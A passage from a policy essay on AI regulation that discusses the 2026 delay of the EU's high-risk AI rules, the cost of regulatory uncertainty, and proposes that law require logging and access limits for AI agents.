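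Frequent rule changes create problems of their own, as the delay to the EU's high-risk AI rules shows. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules, which Euronews reported were due to apply in August 2026. Companies could not safely stop preparing until the proposal became law. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Companies that had spent money to be ready on time gained little over those that had gambled on the delay, and both may take the next deadline less seriously.

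Keeping the original date, however, would have meant enforcing rules that many companies said they couldn't yet follow. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendments as the first formal changes to the act since its adoption in June 2024, intended to address acknowledged problems in applying it. One revision in two years isn't excessive for a field that changes this quickly. Most of the damage came from leaving companies uncertain for eight months.

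How fast to act should therefore depend on how easily someone can undo a mistake. A short deadline for removing reported images is reasonable if a platform can restore a lawful picture after an appeal. A wrongly accused company's reputation is much harder to restore, so the government should wait for good evidence before naming a company as a thief.

A law could already require companies to log what their AI agents do and limit what those agents can access, because neither measure depends on solving prompt injection. Exact technical requirements would become outdated quickly, so they belong in a standard that an agency can revise.
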